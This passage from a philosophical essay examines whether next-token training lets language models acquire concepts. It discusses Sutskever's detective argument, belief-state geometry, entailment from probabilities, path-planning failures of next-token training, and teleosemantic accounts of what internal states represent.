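This is right, but it doesn't help much in settling whether a model manipulates concepts. An n-gram model trained on baseball reports would also predict text about baseball better than text about baking, and its counts of word sequences would fully explain why. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber describe what a language model has learned as a network of associations among tokens, a description many sceptics would accept. They say that their paper is not about whether models are sensitive to meaning.

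They compare the "just a next-token predictor" view with the gene's-eye view in biology, which George Williams first set out and Richard Dawkins popularised. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. Selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest of the genome, pose a difficulty for it. Selection among genes favours these elements, while selection on whole genomes works against them, and a biologist who looks only at genes misses the conflict. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by picking one token after another, but the paragraph has an organisation that a list of separate predictions leaves out.

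They also claim a formal link between the two cases. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner picks each response with probability proportional to its weight, and each success adds to the weight of the response that produced it. If two responses start with a weight of 1 each and a success adds 1 to the first, its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the weights are instead the numbers of individuals of each type in a population, the same arithmetic describes a type that has reproduced. The parallel is real but fits pre-training loosely, because a base model in training doesn't try out a token and wait for a reward, and each adjustment affects the probabilities of all the tokens.

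### "Just autocomplete"

People often state the argument from training as a slogan. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, collect examples, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's remark that language models are "little more than autocomplete on steroids". They object that "it is just an X" does not follow from "it is an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just that, and a van Gogh is pigment in oil but also a work of art.

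A more careful sceptic could add the premise that the features which make a model an autocomplete system fully explain everything it does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has come close to establishing this premise, and that it begs the question. If "everything it does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has granted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't.

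The second reply seems too hasty. A sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as which tokens a model produces after which prompts, and then try to explain it from word statistics alone. If this succeeded, there would be no reason to suppose that the model has concepts, and the sceptic would not have assumed anything improper. The case against the sceptic therefore depends on the first reply, that no one has yet given such an explanation. The explanation would also have to be in terms of word statistics in particular. A complete physical explanation would not be enough, since a pocket calculator adds even though its voltages fully explain every digit on its display.

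An earlier work by Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), makes a related point. It gives the name "Redescription Fallacy" to the argument that a system can't have some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, and it can still produce harmony. Millière and Buckner allow that such an argument can be valid if it comes with evidence that systems fitting the simpler description are inherently incapable of the capacity. Such evidence is easy to find for counting tables, but the term "next-token predictor" covers far more than those.

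Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, instead argues that the slogan confuses the training objective with the product people use, which may also have post-training, search tools and external memory. Lin is equally critical of people who treat these systems as emerging minds. The distinction between objective and product matters for judging chatbots, but it does not affect the argument about base models.

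### The objective as evidence

A sceptic can give up the claim that the training objective *entails* anything about the method learned and still treat it as evidence. Millière and Buckner themselves list the learning objective as relevant evidence, along with architecture, size, training data, behaviour and findings about internal workings. They say only that the first four are often not enough to settle these debates.

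Sometimes the objective does shape the method in a predictable way. In a task from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, a model is given a shuffled list of links that form several paths out from one starting point, and must write out the path that leads to a given goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead. But during training the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it can find each later step by looking up which point is linked to the previous one. Models learn this shortcut but not how to choose the first step, so when they have to generate a path themselves, they pick one more or less at random. The paper attributes this failure to next-token training rather than the transformer design, and the failure occurs even on the same kind of problems the model was trained on.

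The training history also weakens one popular argument that models have concepts. If a tourist orders dinner in flawless Hungarian, her friends may think she speaks it until they notice the phrase book. She may still speak Hungarian, but her order is no longer good evidence that she does. Similarly, training on human writing makes a model likely to produce sensible remarks about cats whether or not it has a concept of a cat, so the remarks alone are poor evidence that it has one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this reasoning the etiological strategy, because it appeals to a behaviour's causal history to undercut claims about a mind. They find it a powerful but not decisive challenge to full-blown claims about the minds of models.

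Bayes' rule shows how the objective and other evidence combine:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the model uses concepts ÷ its probability if it does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that a model uses concepts, and thinks that learning its training objective divides those odds by 4. The odds fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Then an intervention gives a result that is 20 times as probable if the model uses concepts than if it doesn't. The odds rise to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. A negative result would lower the odds instead. Someone who thinks the objective settles the matter has in effect set the odds to zero, so no result could raise them.

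In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Gilestro imagines finding a language model in a probe from another civilisation, with no record of how it was built. Its behaviour and internal states are identical to those of a model we already have. Many people would think the one from the probe more likely to be intelligent. Gilestro accepts that how a system was built is evidence about it, so he doesn't accuse them of inconsistency. He asks how much this evidence can still add once we have studied the system's behaviour and mechanism.

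The training objective affects how a model works only through the weights that training produces. Someone who could read the model's method off its weights would learn nothing more about it from the objective. Researchers can't yet do this for a whole large model, so the objective is still some evidence of the method, especially where nobody has examined the weights, but it becomes less useful as they examine more.

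### Whether anything could count against the denial

If next-token training were enough reason to deny that a model has concepts, no finding about the model's behaviour or internal states could count against the denial, because no finding would change how the model was trained. Gilestro thinks that much scepticism about AI has this form. In what he calls the mimicry trap, people start out committed to the view that some kind of thing can't have a capacity. When it behaves in ways that would count as evidence of the capacity in anything else, they reclassify the behaviour as imitation.

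He asks at what point the sceptic would concede if models kept improving until they matched or exceeded human experts on new problems, and research kept finding more sophisticated representations inside them. A good answer would be a test that someone could run, that would also count as evidence in a person or an animal, and that the sceptic commits to before seeing the result.

The claim that a learner merely imitates can meet this standard. Gilestro describes an experiment in which Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for sugar water. If the bees had only copied, they would have moved the ball they had seen moved, which was farther away. When tested alone, they rolled the closest ball, contrary to what imitation predicted.

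Some people who deny that language models have concepts can also say what evidence would change their minds. Shanahan, for instance, said that a mechanism faithful to logic would lead him to trust a bare model's reasoning. Someone who thinks training finds only word statistics could agree to give up that view if intervening on an internal state changed the model's answers as the state's supposed meaning predicts, including in combinations that the training text never contained. People who credit models with concepts should also be able to say which results would make them withdraw the claim.

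Gilestro's conclusions are also narrower than the charge may suggest. He writes about intelligence, which he defines as flexible success at reaching goals, and says that very few of his claims apply to base models. He also considers it a legitimate, unresolved objection that prediction training produces a simulator of discourse rather than a participant in it.

Others who deny that models manipulate concepts will say that their claim was never a prediction. No experiment could refute the claim that bachelors are unmarried, and that is not a defect in the claim. If having a concept requires something that no text-only system can have, the denial needs a philosophical defence rather than a test. Gilestro accepts this up to a point. He objects to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only form, because he finds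 no independent criterion for distinguishing processing meaning from processing form. He would withdraw his objection if someone supplied a criterion that evidence could bear on.

He puts the objection in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose "real" understanding requires an extra ingredient that makes no difference to a system's behaviour or mechanism. Anything we observe about either is equally probable with or without the ingredient, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds that the ingredient is present never change. This is a good argument against a hidden essence, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks that what a state is about depends on its history. The two models in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of English* differ only in what the writers of their training text were talking about. A historian could discover this difference, even though no study of the models would reveal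 it.

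## Whether accurate prediction requires concepts

A training objective doesn't determine the method a network learns, which is also a problem for anyone who thinks prediction training must produce concepts. They also need the premise that a system can predict human writing *accurately* only if it models what the writing is about. That premise could be true even though an argument from the training objective alone is invalid.

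### The detective and the physicist

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked listeners to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the culprit's name will follow. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who did it. Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text.

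Sutskever argues that text is "a projection of the world", since people write about things that exist and about what they hope for and fear. A network that predicts their words well has in effect compressed them, and he thinks it can do this only by learning some representation of the process that produced the text. As early evidence, he cites a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was favourable. He adds that models trained only on text can identify red as more like orange than like blue. Information about colour enters text slowly, he says, so a model that cannot see needs far more than the billion or so words that a person hears in a lifetime.

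Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who taught Sutskever, made the same argument in a 2023 television interview. He said that a system has to understand the sentence to predict the next word really accurately.

In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a student who asks a physics professor a question. The professor thinks silently and then answers, and a transcript ends up on the internet. Predicting her answer means predicting how she understood the question, what she knows, and how she applied that knowledge. They argue that if a model can predict a novel answer the first time it appears, it can reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

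Gomes and Shyam (2024) defend a weaker position in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. They agree that people have encoded an immense amount of knowledge in text, but they treat next-token prediction as a way of acquiring a language. They think it implies nothing about what a system then does with the language.

The detective and the physicist are good examples of how hard prediction can get. But both arguments are about what a system would need to predict those particular words well, and training rewards only a low average loss. Suppose the novel has eight suspects. A model that has only identified their names gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08 on the culprit's name. A model that has solved the mystery and gives the culprit 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that difference lowers the average loss by 0.00002. This calculation understates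 the value of following the plot, which also helps with other words, but a model can clearly predict most of a novel well without solving the crime. It might also guess the culprit from habits of the genre, such as making the least suspicious guest guilty.

The physicist example has a similar gap. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows if a model predicts novel answers accurately, but a base model's average loss doesn't show whether it does. Gomes and Shyam themselves note that how well a model does on reasoning tests is hard to infer from its loss.

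### Why a table of continuations runs out

There are too many possible word sequences for a complete lookup table. Most of them are nonsense, but a rough count suggests that even the plausible sentences are too numerous. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, cite an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries at least 0.4 nats of information per character. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and the losses above are measured in nats.) A sentence of 100 characters, or about 20 words, then carries at least 40 nats, which corresponds to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, equally likely sentences.

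Ten trillion words of training text contain at most 5 × 10¹¹ sentences of 20 words. Even if no sentence were repeated, a lookup table of them would cover only roughly one in 470,000 of the 20-word sentences that people might plausibly write. There are about 5 × 10³⁴ possible sequences of two such sentences, and the table would cover too few of them to be useful.

A good predictor therefore has to generalise from similar texts, but the count doesn't establish whether the texts are similar in wording or in meaning.

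### Tracking a hidden cause

To prove anything about "the process that produced the text", one has to describe that process exactly. A common choice is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three places in the cycle. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know the machine's place, but can assign a probability to each. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. After each digit, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

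new belief in state j = (sum over all i of belief in state i × P(digit and move to j, given i)) ÷ P(digit)

Suppose the observer starts by giving each place a probability of 1/3 and sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces this digit and the random place produces it half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 that this was the fixed 1. If it was, the next digit is random; otherwise the fixed 0 comes next. Now the observer sees a 0. The random place produces a 0 half the time and the fixed 0 always does, so the two are now equally likely to have produced it. The table shows the resulting beliefs and those after the same digits in the other order.

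| Digits seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random digit next | Probability that the next digit is 0 | Probability that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The prediction for the next digit is the same in all three rows, but the beliefs differ, and so do the predictions for the digit after that. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish some pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token, as with the cat and the dog. It does not need to distinguish pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future.

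Shai and colleagues tested whether small transformers trained on such sequences contain these beliefs. One of their machines has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points that a perfect observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number vectors to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, even when the map was fitted on only a fifth of the data. The pattern emerged gradually as the network trained, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

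Another machine writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could recover the beliefs from all the network's layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

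This is good evidence against the idea that a network trained on next tokens represents only next-token probabilities. However, the linear map is a kind of probe, so the result concerns what information the network's states track and doesn't establish that the network uses that information. The hidden states are also positions in an artificial cycle, which are very different from ordinary concepts such as cats or bridges. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on the moves of a board game, has a somewhat more ordinary subject matter.

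Later papers extend the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention builds the beliefs by moving information between positions. It also notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that large models develop it too, from sequences in the prompt.

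### Hidden concepts behind text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, try to prove something similar about the concepts that people recognise in text. They assume that a set of hidden concepts c, each with a limited number of values, generates both the context x and the next token y:

P(x, y) = sum over all c of P(x given c) × P(y given c) × P(c)

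The concepts may influence one another in almost any way, and the text need not reveal them completely. But once the concepts are fixed, the context must give no further information about the next token. This condition is demanding because the next token can depend on the exact words so far. To predict the word after "To be or not to", the "concepts" would have to include something like *quoting Hamlet, and five words in*.

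Liu and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the true probabilities, and that the output weights for different tokens are varied enough. They then derive a formula for f(x), the vector in the last layer from which the model computes its prediction:

f(x) ≈ A × [log P(c given x)] + b

The square brackets stand for a list of log probabilities, one for each combination of concept values. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector, so the network's vector is approximately a linear function of these log probabilities.

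For example, suppose there are two concepts, the kind of animal (cat or dog) and the number of animals (one or several). In the first context below, the probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the probability of "one" is 0.8. In the second, the probability of "cat" is still 0.9, but the probability of "one" is only 0.3.

| Combination | First context: probability | Logarithm | Second context: probability | Logarithm |
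|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, one | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| Cat, several | 0.18 | −1.71 | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Dog, one | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| Dog, several | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.07 | −2.66 |

The average of the two cat logarithms minus the average of the two dog logarithms is 2.20, the logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, in both contexts. This fixed weighted sum therefore measures the kind of animal regardless of grammatical number. Another weighted sum measures grammatical number, and its value changes from 1.39 in the first context to −0.85 in the second. If the network's vector is a linear function of these logarithms that preserves both sums, each concept has its own direction in the vector space.

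A predictor would contain such sums when some tokens reveal a concept. Suppose that "meows" occurs only with cats, "barks" occurs only with dogs, and "meows" is as common with cats as "barks" is with dogs. Then "meows" is nine times as probable as "barks" in both contexts, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. A transformer computes the logarithm of such a ratio as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last vector, so this sum must equal 2.20 if it predicts perfectly.

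Most tokens are less revealing, and for them the log ratio that the network needs is no longer linear in the log odds of a cat. Suppose that "runs" has probability 0.6 with cats and 0.3 with dogs, and "plays" has the reverse. When the probability of a cat rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log odds of a cat more than double, from 2.20 to 4.60. The logarithm of the ratio of "runs" to "plays" grows by only about a quarter, from 0.55 to 0.68.

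Liu and colleagues handle such cases by adding conditions under which the error goes to zero. One is that the tokens used in the proof must all give nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, which they concede is hard to verify in practice. This condition seems problematic because the matrix A is built from the differences between those probabilities, so shrinking the differences shrinks both the error and the part of the vector that carries the concepts. The proof limits the size of the error but doesn't show that the error is smaller than the part that carries the concepts.

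A sceptic could make the more basic objection that the mathematics does not require c to be a concept anyone would recognise. If c is simply the next token, the equation for P(x, y) still holds and the next token reveals c completely. The theorem then makes the last vector a linear function of the log probabilities of the next token, which everyone already accepted because a transformer's output layer works that way. The theorem is therefore evidence for concepts only if we have independent reasons to think that recognisable concepts generate text in the way Liu and colleagues assume.

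The size of the list is also a problem for recovering the concepts. With 13 two-valued concepts, the list has 8,192 entries, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can't preserve an arbitrary list of that length. *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear map invertible in its conference abstract, but the theorem doesn't prove this in general. Individual concepts might still be recoverable, as in the example, where two numbers determine all four logarithms.

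Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real models have such directions. Liu and colleagues took 27 pairs of expressions that differ in a single two-valued concept, such as male and female. For each pair, they computed the difference between the model's two vectors and trained a linear classifier to tell the two values apart. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the others, as the theory predicts. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a classifier trained to separate two groups tends to align with the difference between them. The theory also covers only the last layer, and Liu and colleagues note that other researchers often find concepts most clearly in the middle layers.

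### Whether probabilities reveal entailment

Having a concept also involves being able to draw inferences with it. Anyone with the concept *vixen*, for example, can infer that a vixen is a fox. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that such inferences can be recovered from the probabilities of texts alone, if the people who wrote the texts followed certain rules.

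The simplest rule is to pick at random from all the sentences one believes to be true. One sentence x then entails another, y, exactly when

P(x followed by y) = P(x followed by x)

Suppose a language has only three sentences: "Cats are animals", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Speakers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two cats. Those who believe he has none can say only the first sentence. Those who believe he has one choose between the first two, and those who believe he has two choose among all three.

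Only the last group says "at least two". Its members follow this with "at least one" as often as they repeat it, so both sequences have a probability of 1/27, or 0.037. Because these probabilities are equal, the formula correctly gives an entailment from "at least two" to "at least one". In the other direction, "at least one" followed by "at least two" also has a probability of 0.037, but "at least one" said twice has a probability of 0.120, because speakers who believe there is only one cat say it too. These probabilities differ, so the formula correctly gives no entailment.

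Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore prove a similar result for speakers who try to be informative without being long-winded, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. Such speakers gain nothing by adding y after x if x already entails it. The test becomes

P(x followed by y) ÷ P(x and then stopping) = P(y followed by y) ÷ P(y and then stopping)

In other words, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

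These theorems are about perfect probabilities, which are hard to estimate by counting sentences, even in a large body of text. For four-word sentences, counting would need an estimated 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For ten-word sentences, the estimate is about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. A model could do better only by generalising from sentences it has seen to sentences it hasn't.

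In 2024, Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and the Llama family. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and models that predicted text more accurately generally did better on the test. The theory implies that people avoid saying what they have already implied, which should make entailed sentences less probable, but on those collections the models gave them higher probability.

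The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves, sum up and spell out conclusions. In samples of books, encyclopedia articles, news and reviews, between about 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them, while for Gricean speakers the figure should be at most about 0.005 per cent. So the models' probabilities do carry information about entailment, but the theorem is wrong about how it gets there.

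Even a correct theorem of this kind would describe only a model's outputs. A researcher could use the formula to extract every entailment from a giant lookup table of perfect probabilities, even though the table would draw no inferences.

### Many mechanisms for the same predictions

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that perfect predictions only partly determine a network's internal state. Multiplying the last vector by any invertible matrix, and the output weights by its inverse, leaves every probability unchanged. A state can also have an extra part that does not affect the output. Hong describes one that drifts at random from token to token while the predictions remain perfect, so the drift has no effect on a loss measured on tokens.

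Even perfect prediction doesn't require a network to represent the causes of a text separately, though doing so can matter for recombining them. Suppose that two independent hidden causes, each with three possible states, jointly produce a text. A network could track the probabilities of all nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. Or it could track each cause separately, which takes two numbers per cause, or four in all. With five such causes, the first method takes 242 numbers and the second takes ten. Both methods give the same predictions when the causes are independent, but only the second has a separate, reusable part for each cause. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn to represent the parts separately, which gives some support to the view that they have concepts.

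A theorem about a perfect predictor also doesn't establish how a network will treat texts unlike its training data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which small transformers tracked the log odds of a hidden cause, as the theory of ideal prediction implies. The theory makes no prediction about sequences held back from training, so the paper explains the transformers' success on those by their design, which may give similar states similar vectors. A test for recombination would also use held-back combinations, so the theory doesn't predict the result of the test that matters most here.

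### Tasks that next-token training fails to teach

By the chain rule, some next-token predictor fits any given body of text, but training may not find it. Training fails to find one, for example, on the path-finding task in Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*.

The transformers reproduced up to 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose the first step of a new path more or less at random. Mamba, a different kind of network, failed in the same way.

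Bachmann and Nagarajan call the models' shortcut of looking up the next link a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's unconscious cues. To confirm that the models used this shortcut, they gave the models a random first step. In almost all settings, the models then followed the path from that step to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

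The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. Once a model can predict the later steps by copying, only the first step provides a useful training signal. Getting it right requires tracing the whole path back from the goal, and a procedure with one faulty part does no better than a guess. If the procedure has five parts, with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the path.

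In the path task, the model never learned the plan. This differs from the more familiar worry that small errors add up during generation. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error on each token has only a 13 per cent chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake, but it might still have learned a good plan and made mistakes only in carrying it out.

The failure is real but easy to overstate. Next-token training worked when Bachmann and Nagarajan changed only the order of the text, having the models write the path backwards from the goal to the start. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also kept next-token training but inserted hints about later steps into the training text, which let models solve longer problems of this kind. Other researchers changed the objective. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) solved the task by training models to predict missing tokens from the text on both sides,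 and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) did well by also training models to predict their own next internal state. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as a minimal adversarial example, constructed to defeat next-token learning.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the path task matters, though it is artificial, because if standard training fails on something this simple, there is reason to doubt that it is sufficient for planning in general. The failure has narrower implications for concepts, since a network can have concepts and still fail to plan. But it is a counterexample to the general claim that training on the products of a process always leads a network to learn that process.

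The order of the text also complicates the detective example. The model predicts the culprit's name after reading all the clues, which is the easy direction because it reads from left to right. The story's writer worked the other way, choosing the culprit first and then planting the clues. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but haven't tested, that a similar problem affects stories in general, where a model may learn to write endings that fit what came before without learning to set up the ending in advance.

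### One claim, two styles

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that even a perfect predictor could give different answers to the same question. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. The first always asserts that a certain bridge opened in 1937, and the second always denies it. They also tend to write in different styles. Let ρ measure how strongly style correlates with author, so that the first author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second with probability (1 − ρ)/2.

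With ρ = 0.4, the first author writes formally 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. Given a formal passage, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first author wrote it:

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

The perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal passage. In an informal one, the same calculation gives 0.3.

Dragonevskiy treats these probabilities as prices for a bet, a standard way to test whether someone's degrees of belief are consistent. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the bridge opened in 1937. A trader can ask formally and sell the model a ticket for 0.7, then ask informally and buy one from it for 0.3. The payments on the two tickets cancel whether or not the bridge opened that year, so the trader keeps 0.4. More data or a larger model wouldn't fix this, because the predictor is already perfect.

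Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is good evidence about who is writing and the model's task was to predict what that person would write. He thinks the problem is that people use the model for a different task from the one it was trained on. Someone who asks in informal English when the bridge opened gives no evidence about the date, and wants the same answer as someone who asks formally.

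The theorem assumes that authors disagree and that their styles identify them, but this is true of much of the internet. The theorem counts against treating a base model's probabilities as the model's own beliefs about the world, since they are partly estimates of who is writing. This is a problem for the stronger readings of Sutskever's argument, according to which better prediction brings a better grasp of the facts, because better prediction may also bring a better grasp of who gets the facts wrong.

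A model may give the same continuation about a bridge a probability of 0.7 in one style of writing and 0.3 in another. This difference doesn't show that the model lacks concepts. It could use one representation of the bridge for both styles and combine it with an estimate of the author, much as people do when they predict what two friends with opposite politics will say about the same tax. It could also keep separate statistics for formal and informal text, with nothing in common between them. Both methods would produce identical probabilities, so we could only find out which one the model uses by examining the network itself.

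## Whether training fixes what a model's internal states are about

Examining a network can reveal which internal states it has and how it uses them. According to some philosophers, it can't reveal what those states are *about*, because that depends on how they arose. In a base model they arose through next-token training, which suggests a more careful version of the argument from training:

- A state represents whatever it has the function of tracking.
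- Its functions come from the selection or learning that produced it.
- Next-token training selected the model's states only for predicting tokens.
- Therefore, the model's states represent only tokens.

Someone who accepts this can agree that a model has a single state for the Golden Gate Bridge and combines it with other states, but still deny that the state is about a bridge.

### Hearts and frogs

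The first two premises come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that the philosophers Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander helped to develop. These theories take the idea of a function from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because that is how past hearts kept animals alive and why hearts exist today. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a state whose function is to track flies makes a mistake when it responds to a bee.

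Learning can also confer functions. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Dretske holds that a mental state represents what it carries information about at the end of the animal's learning period. The theory would not apply to neural networks if functions could not come from learning.

The frog is a stock example of how selection could give a state its function. When a fly crosses a frog's view, detector cells in its retina fire and its tongue strikes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, points out that frogs whose detectors fired at shadows or pellets went hungry, so selection favoured frogs with accurate detectors. But it is hard to say what the detectors' state represents. Suppose that nearly every small, dark, moving thing in the ponds where frogs evolved was a fly, and flies were food. A state that tracked one of these tracked all three, so selection could not favour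 one over the others. When a frog now snaps at a pellet, its state is mistaken if it represents flies or food, but correct if it represents small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that a state's function leaves what it represents indeterminate in this way.

Teleosemanticists respond by adding rules for determining what a state represents. Neander looks at what a toad's state has the function of responding to, and concludes that it represents small, dark, moving things. Millikan looks at what the systems that use the state need, and concludes that it represents food, because the stomach needs food.

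The frog example also shows a gap in the revised argument. Natural selection favoured the frog's state only because it helped frogs survive and reproduce, yet no teleosemanticist concludes that the state represents only survival and reproduction. A part's function is whatever it did that led to success, which for the heart was pumping blood. So even if lowering the loss was the only kind of success in training, we still have to ask what a state did to lower the loss.

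### The bridge or the words

One view is that a state that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, however the bridge is described, lowered the loss by tracking the bridge. An English description and a Japanese one may share no words, and the words likely to follow them differ too, but both are about the bridge.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why training might produce such a state. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model needs fewer parameters to represent a situation than to memorise its descriptions. Suppose people describe the bridge in 200 ways, and 50 facts about it affect which words come later. Connecting every description to every fact takes 10,000 links, but connecting each description and each fact to one shared state takes 250.

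This makes a shared state useful, but it doesn't show that the state is about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe the sceptic's objection that any efficient predictor will contain hidden variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, so a state's correlation with the bridge is not enough for it to represent the bridge.

The other answer is that the state lowered the loss by tracking patterns of words. The comparison with the frog supports this sceptical answer. Frogs would have starved if shadows had caused the same patterns on their retinas. But if a novelist had invented the bridge and people had written the same texts, the model's state would have lowered the loss just as much. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, likewise concludes that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics.

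Cases where texts are wrong about the world also seem to support the view that a model's internal states are about words. If 80 per cent of the texts that date a bridge's opening give the same wrong year, a model does best by giving that year a probability of 0.8. Training therefore favours states that track what people write about the date over states that track the actual date.

However, people with false beliefs about a bridge are still thinking about that bridge, and a state that identifies the subject of a text can do so correctly even when the text is wrong. Suppose a model's state for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to "the orange bridge" in an essay whose writer means a bridge in another city. The model will then assign more probability to words about San Francisco, and its loss will usually rise. The state helps prediction when it matches the writer's subject, which suggests that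 its function may be to track that subject. What the writer is discussing is a fact about a person rather than about words. When the writer is discussing a real bridge, the state is indirectly connected to that bridge through the writer's thoughts.

Selection alone doesn't settle which of these answers is right, just as it doesn't for the frog. On Neander's approach, the state might represent phrases that describe the bridge. On Millikan's, it might represent the upcoming words, since later layers use the state to predict them. But if a state always represented its nearest cause, the frog's state would represent a pattern on its own retina. A sceptic who thinks the model's state represents words, but denies that the frog's represents retinal patterns, needs a reason to treat them differently. The best one is that retinal patterns without flies would not have fed the frogs, while the model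 would have done equally well on the same text if the bridge had not existed. This is a reasonable basis for the sceptic's conclusion, but it is a further premise about how to assign functions.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors in a model trained only on text can be about anything outside text, independently of how people interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a symbol leads only to more symbols. A language model works with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but it seems to have the same difficulty.

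They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of a football to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual footballs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of sights, sounds and movements, such as kicking |
| Relational | Other words and concepts, such as "goal" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "football" |
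| Epistemic | Information about footballs in a database |

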